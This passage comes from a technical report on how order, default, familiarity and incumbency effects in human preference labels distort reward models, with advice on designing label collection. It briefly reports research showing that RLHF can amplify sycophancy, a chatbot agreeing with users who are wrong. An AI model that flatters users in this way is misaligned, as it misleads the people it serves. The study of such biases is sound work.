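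Separate estimates for each rater are noisy. With 200 labels from evenly matched pairs, the standard error is 0.14, so many raters with no order effect would appear to have one. It is better to assume that raters' values vary around a common average and to estimate how widely they vary. Mattos and Ramos do this for raters' differing opinions of each item, and the same technique works for δ. Suppose the average is 0.1 and the true values have a standard deviation of 0.2. A rater whose own labels give 0.6 would then be estimated at 0.43, because about a third of the gap between 0.6 and the average probably comes from chance. A standard deviation of 0.2 corresponds to the correlation of 0.01 in the earlier example, so even modest differences between raters can triple the number of labels needed.

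A rater's characteristics, such as age or experience, normally cancel out because they are the same for both responses, but they can still affect δ. For example, an interaction term between experience and the slot variable would show whether new raters favour the first response more than experienced ones do.

A separate term for text length is useful when responses range from a sentence to several pages, since effort saving and memory should both matter more for long texts. The collector can replace δ with δ₀ + δ₁ × length and test whether δ₁ differs from zero. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses a more flexible model in which position bias can vary with the context, such as the prompt. *DIAL* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges' sensitivity to order depends on the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. People's sensitivity might vary too, since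 HelpSteer3-Preference shows a tilt in code but not overall.

If only one model's answers are unusually long, Butler and Whelan's model, which has a separate home advantage for each team, may be more suitable. It gives every AI model two strengths, one for the first slot and one for the second. Butler and Whelan note that a single home advantage often fits sports data, though sometimes only because there are too few games to show that the advantage differs between teams.

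Testing whether δ depends on how close a pair is takes more care, because even a constant δ changes more votes in close pairs than in lopsided ones. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second slot's lead is ln(18.5/14.8) = 0.22 among slight preferences and ln(23.1/21.7) = 0.06 among stronger ones. A constant δ could produce this gap, since raters mostly express strong preferences when quality decides the result. Swapped duplicates allow a fairer test, because if δ is constant, ½ ln(n_FF/n_SS) should be the same for close and lopsided pairs. This requires sorting the pairs by other raters' judgements, since sorting them by the votes under analysis would put many of the votes that order changed into the "close" group.

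Order could also matter more when both responses are good, since satisficing depends on an acceptable first answer. Glickman provides a model that could test this, in which both the order effect and the chance of a tie depend on the pair's average strength. In the chess data, White's δ rises from 0.18 between average players to 0.22 between players two units stronger. The evidence for that increase is weak, as the lower end of its 95 per cent interval is zero. The evidence on draws is firmer. Without White's advantage, the fitted formula predicts draws in 24 per cent of games between average players and 28 per cent between the stronger ones. (Glickman gives the second figure as 49 per cent, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

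Extra terms require much more data. Detecting a difference of 0.10 between the δs for short and long responses takes about 12,500 comparisons, split evenly between the two groups. That is four times as many as it takes to detect an overall δ of 0.10. A collector with a few thousand labels can estimate one δ reasonably well and check for large differences between groups, but can't rule out small ones.

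## How these effects reach the reward model

A pointwise reward model scores one response at a time, so it can't learn that the left-hand response tends to win. If software assigns positions at random, an order effect makes the reward model learn smaller score differences between responses. If one model's responses usually occupy the favoured position, the reward model can learn to give that model's style higher scores.

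### Random slots shrink reward differences

Let Δ be the reward difference between responses a and b without an order effect, and δ the log-odds advantage of the first slot. Response a wins with probability σ(Δ + δ) when it comes first and σ(Δ − δ) when it comes second. With random slots, its average chance of winning is

p = ½[σ(Δ + δ) + σ(Δ − δ)].

The reward model never receives the slot, so training moves its reward difference towards the log-odds of p. If a is slightly better than b, p exceeds a half by about Δ × σ(δ)(1 − σ(δ)), because σ has that slope at both δ and −δ. Around a half, log-odds change four times as fast as probability. The learned difference is therefore about

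Δ × 4σ(δ)(1 − σ(δ)).

Here σ(δ) is the first slot's share of wins between equally good responses. A 60:40 tilt multiplies small differences by 4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.96. Larger differences lose a smaller proportion of their size, as the full formula shows:

| First slot's share in an even pair | δ | Factor for close pairs | A difference of 1 becomes | A difference of 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
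| 53% | 0.13 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 2.99 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 2.93 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 2.54 |
| 86% | 1.82 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1.98 |

The top row matches the upper estimate for HelpSteer2-Preference, where the shrinkage would be too small to matter. The bottom row matches Copilot Arena, where small differences would shrink by about half.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that influences on raters act like extra noise if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, and that averaging over many labels reduces such noise. With random slots, averaging does remove the chance variation from which response came first, but it doesn't remove the shrinkage, because p itself is closer to a half. To identify the better of two close responses with the same confidence as when there is no tilt, a collector needs about 9 per cent more labels with a 60:40 tilt, 78 per cent more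 with 75:25 and more than four times as many with 86:14.

Whatever the value of δ, p is above a half whenever a is better than b, so shrinkage alone doesn't make the worse response more likely to win. A reward model must also fit many comparisons at once, using one score per response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied this problem for any "hidden context", meaning an influence on the labels that the reward model doesn't receive as input. They proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others if the collector draws pairs uniformly at random.

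Their proof assumes that presentation order doesn't matter, so that a's chance of beating b and b's chance of beating a add up to one. Randomizing the order satisfies this condition on average. A better response has a higher average chance against every rival, so in expectation it also receives a higher score and no ranking is reversed.

This rule can fail when raters compare only some pairs of responses. Suppose that response a scores 3 above a weak response and response b scores 3.1 above it. Raters compare a only with the weak response. They never compare b with the weak response directly, but two intermediate responses link them in three steps of about 1.03 each. A 75:25 tilt shrinks a's lead over the weak response to 2.54 and b's to 2.38, so the reward model ranks a higher even though b is better. This reversal requires a strong tilt and two nearly equal responses.

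A more likely exception arises if some responses gain more than others from coming first. Suppose response a opens with a confident answer and gains 0.4 in log-odds from the first slot, because hurried raters accept it without reading on. Response b is equally good but opens with a clarifying question, and gains nothing from coming first. Response a then wins 60 per cent of the time when it is first and 50 per cent when it is second, or 55 per cent overall. The reward model would therefore score it 0.2 higher, even though the slots were random, and would learn to favour confident openings because raters were in a hurry. Ballots offer some support for this, since Firoozi and Carney found that first place helped candidates with relevant job titles about twice as much as those without.

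### What smaller differences do to the chatbot

Developers usually train a chatbot to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting model. They subtract a penalty, β times a measure of the distance between the two models' response probabilities. Zhang and colleagues use the standard solution to this problem:

probability after training ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β).

Shrinking every reward difference to 0.75 of its size has the same effect as dividing β by 0.75, which raises the penalty by a third. If two responses start out equally likely and differ by 1 in reward, and β is 0.5, training makes the better one 7.4 times as likely as the other without the shrinkage and 4.5 times as likely with it. A developer who chooses β by trying several values could undo most of this effect without knowing its cause. For a 60:40 tilt, the penalty rises by only 4 per cent.

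Shrinking all the differences between rewards by the same factor does not affect some uses of them. In best-of-N selection, a chatbot writes N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the outcome depends only on how the rewards rank the responses, which this shrinkage does not change.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the chatbot write several responses to each prompt. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Writing-Zero*). If shrinkage multiplies all the rewards in a group by the same factor, that factor cancels out.

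Shrinkage that varies between prompts is harder to undo. If raters show no order effect on short chat prompts but a 75:25 tilt on long coding prompts, reward differences shrink by about a quarter in coding but not in chat. Chat prompts then have more influence on the network that both tasks share, and the chatbot stays closer to its starting behaviour in coding. Changing β to correct for this in coding would also affect chat. GRPO would restore much of the balance, because it rescales rewards separately for each prompt.

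### An experiment with flipped labels

Wu measured how reward models respond to flipped labels. The study did not manipulate slots, but the two kinds of damage are comparable for close pairs. Flipping a random share f of the labels multiplies small reward differences by 1 − 2f. Flipping 2 per cent has the same effect as a 60:40 tilt with random slots, and flipping 12.5 per cent has the same effect as a 75:25 tilt.

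Wu first tested whether people would notice a wrong label, in the experiment described earlier. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses four times for each of 50 online workers. The workers missed 91 per cent of the swaps, and 39 of them missed all four. After each swap, they had to give a reason for "their" choice. The reason defended the substituted response in 21 per cent of cases and fitted the response the worker had actually chosen in 34.5 per cent. Most of the other reasons were too vague to match to either.

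Raters are therefore unlikely to notice when the software records a vote wrongly. The workers had voted before the swap, and many of their reasons still fitted the original choice, so the result doesn't mean that 91 per cent of votes are arbitrary.

For the second part, Wu used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic. Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" responses in 0 to 50 per cent of its 160,800 training pairs, then trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion. Accuracy was the share of 8,552 test pairs in which the reward model scored the human choice higher. The table shows the results for the smaller model. Its last column gives the order effect that would shrink the measured preference in close pairs by as much as the swaps do, if the responses were shown in random order.

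| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Equivalent tilt for close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 72:28 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 82:18 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 89:11 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 100:0 |

Accuracy barely changes at first as labels are flipped, because it measures only which response scores higher, not by how much. The average reward difference between chosen and rejected responses is more sensitive. It halved when Wu flipped about 16 per cent of the labels for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger one.

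Even with 10 per cent of its training labels flipped, the smaller reward model ranked 11 per cent of the test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels. Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy, which fell by only 0.9 points because about 6 per cent of the pairs changed from right to wrong and 5 per cent from wrong to right.

Flipping labels also made the reward model depend more on length. The correlation between response length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent flipped. With half flipped, the labels carried no information about quality, yet the reward model still tended to rank longer responses higher. A strong order effect might have a similar result, since it also makes labels less informative about quality, but Wu's experiment didn't test that.

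Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N selection. A chatbot wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the response it scored highest from up to 64 of them, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected responses. Selection raised the average score by 0.335 when the selecting model was trained on intact labels, but did no better than random selection when half of those labels were flipped.

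Every damaged reward model still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of responses it chose from grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Wu judged the picks with another reward model rather than with human raters. Wu also did not train a chatbot on the damaged rewards, so the experiment shows the effect on selection but not on a finished chatbot.

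Which labels were wrong mattered as well as how many. Wu flipped 30 per cent of the labels in two further ways, choosing the pairs with either the smallest or the largest reward differences. Flipping the pairs with the smallest differences nearly destroyed the signal in both kinds of reward model. The smaller model then ranked 40 per cent of the test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels, compared with 23 per cent when Wu flipped the pairs with the largest differences.

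Wu reversed every label in the closest pairs. Order effects also change votes mainly in close pairs, but they do less harm than Wu's result suggests when responses are assigned to slots at random. In that case they move the votes in close pairs nearer to an even split, and the better response stays ahead. An order effect tied to one model is closer to Wu's condition, because it can make the worse response win close pairs consistently.

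### When one model has the better slot

If model A's responses always come first, its log-odds of beating model B rise from Δ to Δ + δ in every comparison, and the learned difference between the models includes all of δ. With a δ of 0.13, A gains about 23 Elo points. If the order were random, the same δ would shrink small differences by less than half a per cent.

Partial confounding gives a partial bonus. If A comes first in a share q of its comparisons with B,

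p = qσ(Δ + δ) + (1 − q)σ(Δ − δ),

and for small effects the learned difference is about Δ + (2q − 1)δ. Suppose that A comes first 70 per cent of the time and raters have a 60:40 tilt. Against an equally good B, A wins 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 per cent of the time. That gives it a lead of 0.16 in reward, or 28 Elo points. If B were really 0.1 better, A would still win 51.6 per cent of the comparisons, and more labels would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

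The same approximation works for incumbency if the incumbency coefficient κ replaces δ and q becomes the share of raters who already use A, assuming the rest use B. Randomizing the slots doesn't reduce this effect, because a response from the rater's current model keeps its advantage on either side of the screen.

Defaults can also be confounded with the type of response. Suppose an interface preselects whichever response an AI judge scored higher. If raters tend to keep that selection, the reward model learns some of the judge's preferences, even when the preselected response appears equally often on the left and the right.

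A reward model doesn't receive the name of the model that wrote a response, so the bonus can only depend on features of the text. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that reward models respond to the styles of particular language models. They measured how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model than under a panel of others, then correlated these figures with the scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of some individual language models.

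Fein and colleagues did not trace these correlations to slots, and some may reflect real differences in quality. But the correlations show how a slot advantage could persist even when the record no longer includes the slot. If the reward model distinguishes A's responses mainly by their bulleted lists, it may also give extra reward to other models' responses that contain such lists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which traces biases in reward models to their training data, concludes that standard RLHF can magnify subtle quirks in the data.

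Training the chatbot can enlarge the bonus's effect further. If the starting chatbot writes in A's style half the time, both styles are equally useful, and A's style has a bonus of 0.13, training with β at 0.5 raises the share of responses in A's style to 56 per cent. With β at 0.1, a much weaker penalty, the same bias in the labels raises the share to 79 per cent.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Training increases a behaviour when responses that show it have higher average values of e^(reward / β) than those that don't. The change also depends on how much the starting model varies, so training has little to amplify if the chatbot almost never writes in A's style. In their experiments on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, rewards often favoured sycophantic responses and shifted the chatbot's responses in every configuration.

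### A pairwise model can learn the slot itself

If a developer trains a pairwise reward model on responses in the order the raters saw them, the model can learn δ along with what makes a response good. If it does, its log-odds for the first response are about Δ + δ, so it favours whichever response is entered first. A developer who uses it to compare two versions of a chatbot and always enters the new one first gives the new version an undeserved advantage. Shuffling the responses before training hides the raters' order from the model, but the labels still have the same shrinkage as for a pointwise model.

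A pairwise model can also acquire a slot preference that the labels don't contain. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, examined a small evaluator that reads a language model's internal activity as it processes two responses. Kirin trained it on 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, putting the preferred response first or second at random. A positive score s(a, b) means that the evaluator picks a when a comes first. Scoring the same pair in both orders separates two parts:

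content part = ½[s(a, b) − s(b, a)]

order part = ½[s(a, b) + s(b, a)]

If the score were exactly Δ + δ, the content part would be Δ and the order part δ. After the evaluator's second pass through the training data, the order part of its score was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. The evaluator identified the preferred response in 94.9 per cent of 8,552 test pairs when that response came first, but in 19.2 per cent when it came second. In 75.8 per cent of the pairs, it picked the first response in both orders. Using the content part alone, it was right 64.7 per cent of the time.

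The first version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2 per cent accuracy on a test that always put the preferred response first. Kirin had checked for an order effect by swapping the order of responses in 100 pairs. The scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. This seemed reassuring, but the check could not have detected a constant bonus for the first slot, because such a bonus leaves the correlation unchanged.

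The bonus for the first slot had vanished by the fourth pass through the data, while accuracy based on the content part stayed between 63.7 and 65.3 per cent throughout. Random order did not consistently reinforce a preference for the first slot, so the preference seems to have been a temporary effect of training. A developer who stopped training after the second pass would still have had a badly biased evaluator.

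Jia and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a pairwise reward model for creative writing. They began with example judgements by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the first response the higher score about 60 per cent of the time. They kept only pairs Claude had judged correctly in both orders, and trained the model on each pair in both orders. The model still favoured the second response at first. After further training on balanced pairs, it chose the first response close to 50 per cent of the time. Balanced training data evidently can't guarantee a balanced model at every stage, so developers need to test the finished model in both orders.

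Fein and colleagues report a different kind of "position bias", which concerns where an answer appears in a list of options within a text. It can therefore affect a pointwise reward model, which never compares two responses.

### Familiarity stays with the text

Randomizing the order of responses does not remove the familiarity effect, so even a pointwise reward model can learn it directly. Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the effect in HelpSteer, also looked at four other preference datasets. The preferred response was the more predictable one in about 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset and the language model used to measure predictability. These figures are weaker evidence than the HelpSteer result because they are not adjusted for differences in quality and because GPT-4, rather than people, labelled one of the datasets.

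In Zhang and colleagues' formula, α is the weight that raters give to a response's log-probability under the starting model. Putting that reward into the standard solution gives

probability after training ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true usefulness / β).

Suppose that the starting model is three times as likely to tell a familiar joke as an equally useful but less familiar one. If α/β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.5, so after training the model is 3^1.5, or about 5.2, times as likely to tell the familiar joke. The α of 0.57 from HelpSteer can't go directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

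Familiarity might build up over several rounds of training. People use the trained chatbot, grow used to its style and then vote on responses for the next version. The extent of the build-up depends on two things: whether each round starts from the original model or the latest one, and whether raters' sense of the familiar stays fixed or follows the latest chatbot. With α/β at 0.5 and the same two jokes, the formula gives these odds in favour of the familiar one after three rounds:

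| Each round starts from | Raters' taste stays fixed | Raters' taste follows the latest chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 5.2 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| The latest model | 15.6 to 1 | 40.8 to 1 |

The effect doesn't accumulate if every round restarts from the original model and raters' taste stays fixed. If each round continues from the latest model, the effect accumulates even when taste stays fixed, because each round adds another bonus for ordinary text. It accumulates fastest when the starting model and the raters' taste both change from round to round.

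Several things could slow this down. People may tire of a phrase they meet too often, which would make α smaller or even negative. Very predictable responses may also become less useful, and a large enough loss of usefulness would outweigh the appeal of their familiarity. As the chatbot's responses grow more alike, raters also have fewer unusual ones to choose from.

If AI judges supply the labels, their taste may not follow the chatbot's style. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing as a judge. The fixed-taste column is probably the better guide for such judges, though the result is only weak evidence of how people's tastes change.

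Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wu tested the argument about repeated rounds. Zhang and colleagues' derivation covers a single round, and Wu leaves changes in preference over repeated rounds to future work. The odds in the table are calculated from the formula's assumptions, not measured. A direct test would train a chatbot for several rounds and, in each round, collect blind votes from regular users of the latest version and from people who had never used it. If regular use changes what people prefer, the two groups' votes should differ more with each round.

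## How to design label collection against them

Most order, default and incumbency effects are cheap to control before collection starts and hard to repair afterwards. A collector can take the main steps in this order:

| Step | What it addresses | Cost | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Randomise slots for each rater and pair | Order effects tied to one response or model | A few lines of software | Raters still lean, which adds noise and shrinks reward differences |
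| 2. Record the slot each response had on screen | Order effects nobody can measure later | One extra field | Everything, since a record corrects nothing by itself |
| 3. Balance slots within each pair of models | Uneven splits that arise by chance | Some scheduling | Responses that gain more than others from coming first |
| 4. Hide model names and deliver both responses alike | Brand loyalty and differences in loading | Some waiting | Styles that raters recognise |
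| 5. Leave every choice and slider unset | Default effects | An extra click and some missing answers | Habits such as clicking the same button |
| 6. Repeat some pairs with the slots swapped | Uncertainty about the size of the order effect | One label per repeat | The effect itself |
| 7. Check the first batch before scaling up | Faults in the software or the instructions | A short delay | Effects too small for the batch to detect |

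### A separate order for every rater

The first step is to randomize which option appears on the left and which on the right. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI video generators, did this independently for every pair of videos when collecting 2,696 votes from seven annotators. When several raters judge the same pair, the software should also randomize the sides separately for each rater.

Suppose two responses are equally good and each rater picks the favoured slot 53.3 per cent of the time, the share that response 2 won in HelpSteer2-Preference. If three raters all see the same order, the chance that at least two of them pick that slot is

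0.533³ + 3 × 0.533² × 0.467 = 0.549.

When all raters see the same order, the majority picks the favoured slot 54.9 per cent of the time, more often than any single rater does. A majority of 101 raters would pick it about 75 per cent of the time, so adding raters makes the effect of one random order look like a consensus. Drawing the order separately for each rater gives neither response an advantage on average. Balancing the orders is better still, for example by showing each order to two of four raters. With three raters, a two-to-one split means that the response shown twice in the favoured slot wins the majority 51.7 per cent of the time.

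High agreement between raters doesn't rule out an order effect if they all saw the items in the same order. Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, tested this on a different task, judging whether web pages were relevant to a search. They collected eight labels for each of 32,375 topic-page pairs, four from assessors who saw the pages in random order and four from assessors who first saw the pages that many search systems had ranked highly. Agreement and time per page were about the same for both orders. But the sorted order made assessors favour the pages it put first, and labels from the two orders could produce quite different rankings of the search systems.

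That was a sequence effect, so the software should also shuffle the order in which each rater meets the pairs. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, by Eckman, Beck and colleagues, reports preliminary results from a study of 1,007 online workers. In it, 51 per cent of labels called a set of tweets hateful when milder tweets came first, but only 33 per cent did when more hateful ones came first. Shuffling has a drawback for some projects. As Eckman and colleagues point out in their position paper, it rules out active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next item to label based on what would most help train the model.

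### Recording and balancing the slots

When the labeling software displays a pair of responses, it should record each one's position, along with the rater, the prompt and the model that produced each response. The letters A and B in a finished dataset can't replace this record, because someone may have assigned them after the vote, as Wedgwood and colleagues did.

Random assignment can still split the slots unevenly. If software tosses a fair coin for each of 100 comparisons between two models, there is a 5.7 per cent chance that one of them gets the first slot at least 60 times. With 30 models there are 435 pairings, so about 25 would be that uneven. If raters choose the first slot 60 per cent of the time in evenly matched pairs, a model that comes first in 60 of 100 comparisons gains about 0.08 in log-odds.

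To keep either model from appearing first more often, the software can prepare a shuffled list of presentation orders for each pair of models, with each order used five times in every block of ten comparisons. If order effects might differ between tasks, such as chat and code, each task needs its own list. Balancing the order can't help when one response gains more than the other from being shown first, as a response with a confident opening might when raters are hurried.

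### Hidden names and equal delivery

Source labels can change which text people prefer. In an experiment reported in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people compared literary passages by human writers and by AI. They chose the AI passage 47.8 per cent of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5 per cent when the labels were reversed. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) also found that people preferred text labelled "Human Generated" when the label was wrong. Model names may have a smaller effect, because people may care less about which company made an AI than about whether a text came from a human or an AI, but the 13.7-point shift is still good evidence for hiding model names.

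The way a response arrives on screen can matter even more. From March 2026, when a user entered a prompt that a model had already answered, compar:IA chose at random whether to show the stored answer or generate a new one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, over a median of 4.3 seconds, while stored ones filled their side of the screen in a median of 0.3 seconds.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found 265 texts that had received votes both as fresh answers, which appeared gradually, and as stored answers, which appeared at once. The same text won 57 per cent of its decisive votes when fresh and 29 per cent when stored, a difference of about 1.2 in log-odds. Voters were also more likely to call the stored version superficial or incorrect. The side of the screen made no visible difference. The left-hand answer won 50 per cent of decisive votes when both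 answers were fresh and 49 per cent when both were stored, though these figures come from subsets of only 363 votes.

A collector could create this problem by storing the current model's answers to save money and generating only the challenger's live. The challenger would then gain an advantage that looks like quality. Streaming both responses at the same speed, or holding both back until they are complete, avoids this. *WorldJen*'s interface loads the next two pairs while the annotator watches the current one, which works when the responses already exist. Holding back live answers can make volunteers less likely to continue. Chen and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the wait for a first exchange lowers the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points.

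### Nothing preselected

No response should be preselected, and the button for the next pair should stay inactive until the rater chooses. A slider for strength of preference should also start unset and require an answer. *Where Should I Start?* reports four web survey experiments with between 490 and 3,744 participants each. On 101-point sliders, significantly more people answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the slider started there. The starting position had no consistent effect on 7-point or 21-point scales. Leaving the slider unset until the person clicked produced few missing answers on these shorter scales but more on the 101-point one.

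Buttons are probably safer than a slider of any length. *Clicks, Drags, and Whips* (Blumberg, 2025) describes ten experiments by Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav with nearly 23,000 participants. People who dragged a slider gave answers closer to its starting point than people who clicked buttons. For example, on a scale from 1 to 8, they rated the statement "I am bossy" 3.77 on average, compared with 4.02 for those who clicked. When the slider started on the right, answers moved to the right. If a preference slider has response A at the left end and B at the right, starting it at the left would tend to favour A. Seven unmarked buttons avoid this, and seven is within the range where missing answers were rare.

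### More pairs or both orders

Showing every pair in both orders puts each response in each slot equally often, but it halves the number of different pairs a fixed budget can cover. Showing each pair once, with the orders balanced exactly across pairs, is usually a better use of the money.

Suppose a collector can afford 1,000 labels to compare models A and B. Raters choose A's response 80 per cent of the time on half the prompts and 20 per cent on the other half. In every pair, coming first adds 10 percentage points to a response's chance of winning and coming second takes 10 away. The standard error of A's overall win rate depends on the design:

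| Design | Different pairs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Slots drawn at random | 1,000 | 1.58 |
| Slots balanced exactly | 1,000 | 1.55 |
| Every pair in both orders | 500 | 1.82 |

To match the precision of exact balance, the design with both orders would need 38 per cent more labels. The reason is general. Let p be A's average win rate, e the shift caused by the slot and τ² the variance of A's win rate from one pair to another. The variance of the estimate, multiplied by the number of labels, is

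- random slots: p(1 − p)
- exact balance: p(1 − p) − e²
- both orders: p(1 − p) − e² + τ².

Labelling each pair in both orders is better than randomising the order only if the effect of position is larger than the variation between pairs (e² > τ²). It is never better than labelling each pair once, with exactly half the pairs in each order, provided that position shifts every pair by the same amount and the labels are independent. Labelling each pair once also covers more prompts for the same number of labels, which should help a reward model, though this is an inference and not an experimental result.

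The ranking reverses if the aim is to measure the order effect itself, because swapped duplicates remove differences in quality from the estimate of δ. A sensible compromise is to show most pairs once and repeat a minority in swapped order. With 10,000 labels, a collector could show 9,000 pairs once and 500 twice. If the same slot wins both times in 15 per cent of the duplicates, the standard error of δ is about 0.12, small enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.3 but not much less. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 1,300 duplicates.

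### When one rater sees both orders

If the same rater judges both versions of a pair, the second verdict may partly reflect memory of the first. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, repeated an early question at the end of a web survey, about 20 minutes and 127 questions later. When asked, 60 per cent of respondents could reproduce their first answer, though the researchers estimated that only 17 per cent did so from memory. Neither longer gaps within the survey nor a one-minute task designed to interfere with memory reduced the memory effect.

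An older Dutch study, which Schwarz and colleagues set out to update, found that memory effects disappeared after about 24 minutes when the intervening questions were on similar subjects, but only after 80 minutes when they were on other subjects. Preference labelling involves many similar items, so labellers should forget faster, but two long texts offer more details to recognise than a survey question does. Nobody has established the right gap for preference labels, so it is safer to repeat a pair on another day than at the end of the same session.

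Fatigue is less of a problem for the estimate. If a tired rater relies more on the slot, δ will be larger at the second showing than at the first, and the formula for swapped duplicates will give the average of the two values. That average is still a fair description of the whole session. But repeats take up the rater's time and may make the rater less careful with the remaining labels.

Another option is to give the two orders to different raters. This prevents a rater's memory of the first label from affecting the second, but the raters may have different tastes, so the quality difference no longer cancels exactly and the estimate of δ moves towards zero.

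People sometimes change their preferences even when the order of the responses isn't swapped. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons, including 73.9 per cent of those where they had first called one response much better and 58.6 per cent of those where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that about a third of swapped duplicates could conflict even with no order effect.

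A collector can allow for noise by also repeating some pairs in the same order. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used both same-order and swapped repeats with an AI model that chose between pairs of statements. The winner changed in only 1.4 per cent of same-order repeats, but in 8.8 per cent of swapped repeats in one study and 8.5 per cent in another, so noise alone can't explain the reversals. The model favoured the second statement by 3.6 percentage points in the first study and neither by more than half a point in the other, so the audit has to record the direction of the reversals as well as their number.

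*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a cheaper check, which is to look for contradictions such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No pair is repeated, so the rater has no earlier verdict to remember. The check requires at least three responses to the same prompt and assumes that the rater applies the same criteria throughout.

### Ties, layout and separate scores

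A tie button lets raters with no preference avoid picking a slot. Suppose 30 per cent of votes come from these raters, who pick the first slot 60 per cent of the time if they have to choose, and the other votes split evenly. The first slot then wins 53 per cent of all votes. If the raters with no preference declare a tie instead, the first slot loses this advantage.

Many labels can be lost to ties, which make up 30 to 40 per cent of comparisons in the three datasets that *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examines. Rating systems predicted results 1 to 3 per cent better when they ignored those ties, which suggests that a tie often doesn't mean that two models are equally good. The question may have been easy, or the rater may have wanted to move on. Labellers may choose a "don't know" button less often. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer than 3 per cent of labellers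 chose it, with no effect on the overall distribution of labels.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forcing raters to choose distorts the strength of preference that a reward model learns, because real ties enter the data as wins. This assumes that raters split real ties evenly. An order effect breaks that assumption for any one rater, but randomizing the order of the responses restores it on average.

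None of these works compares order effects between forced choice and a format that allows ties, so this advice rests on reasoning. A forced choice suits the first batch because it reveals raters' habits. A tie option suits the main collection if the training software can use ties, but if the software discards them, the money spent on those labels is wasted. Declaring a tie should take as many clicks as choosing a response, so that it isn't the easiest way to finish.

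Experiments do exist on whether to show responses one at a time or side by side, though they come from translation. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same texts in three ways. Agreement is on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
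|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choose between two side by side | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mark errors in two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Showing translators two translations side by side improved agreement only slightly when they simply chose between them. Marking errors in both helped more, at least for German. But choosing directly cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

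Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators score between one and four Japanese versions of an English text at a time. The time per segment fell from 78 seconds with one version on screen to 55 with two and 54 with three. Different annotators' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 20 points out of 100 with one version and 17 with three. However, the same annotator's repeated scores for a translation differed by 14 points with two versions on screen, compared with 10 with one.

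Scores barely depended on a translation's position on the screen, and showing a better translation alongside lowered them by only about half a point. These results are encouraging for side-by-side display, but the annotators had to mark errors in every version, so they could hardly stop after the first, as a rater who only votes can. Showing versions one at a time would prevent both that shortcut and direct comparison, but it would expose each score to sequence effects.

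Asking raters to score each response before choosing should have a similar benefit, since it gives them a reason to read both. It doesn't guarantee balance, since raters in HelpSteer2-Preference scored both responses first and still chose response 2 more often. Separate scores are worth the extra work when responses are long and raters are likely to hurry, but this recommendation is also based on reasoning.

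### Crossing models and conversations

An incumbent model has usually written the earlier part of the conversation, and randomising slots and hiding names doesn't remove this advantage. A crossed design can measure it. At the start of each conversation, the software randomly picks model A or B to write the first few turns. Both models then answer the user's next message, in random slots and without names, so each model sometimes follows its own turns and sometimes the other model's. The user's messages always fit the conversation because the user was talking to the model that wrote the earlier turns.

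Suppose that people who normally use A choose its answer 60 per cent of the time after A's own turns and 50 per cent after B's. Let L be A's lead in strength, κ the advantage a model has among its regular users, and c the advantage of having written the earlier turns, all in log-odds. Then

L + κ + c = ln(60/40) = 0.41
L + κ − c = ln(50/50) = 0.

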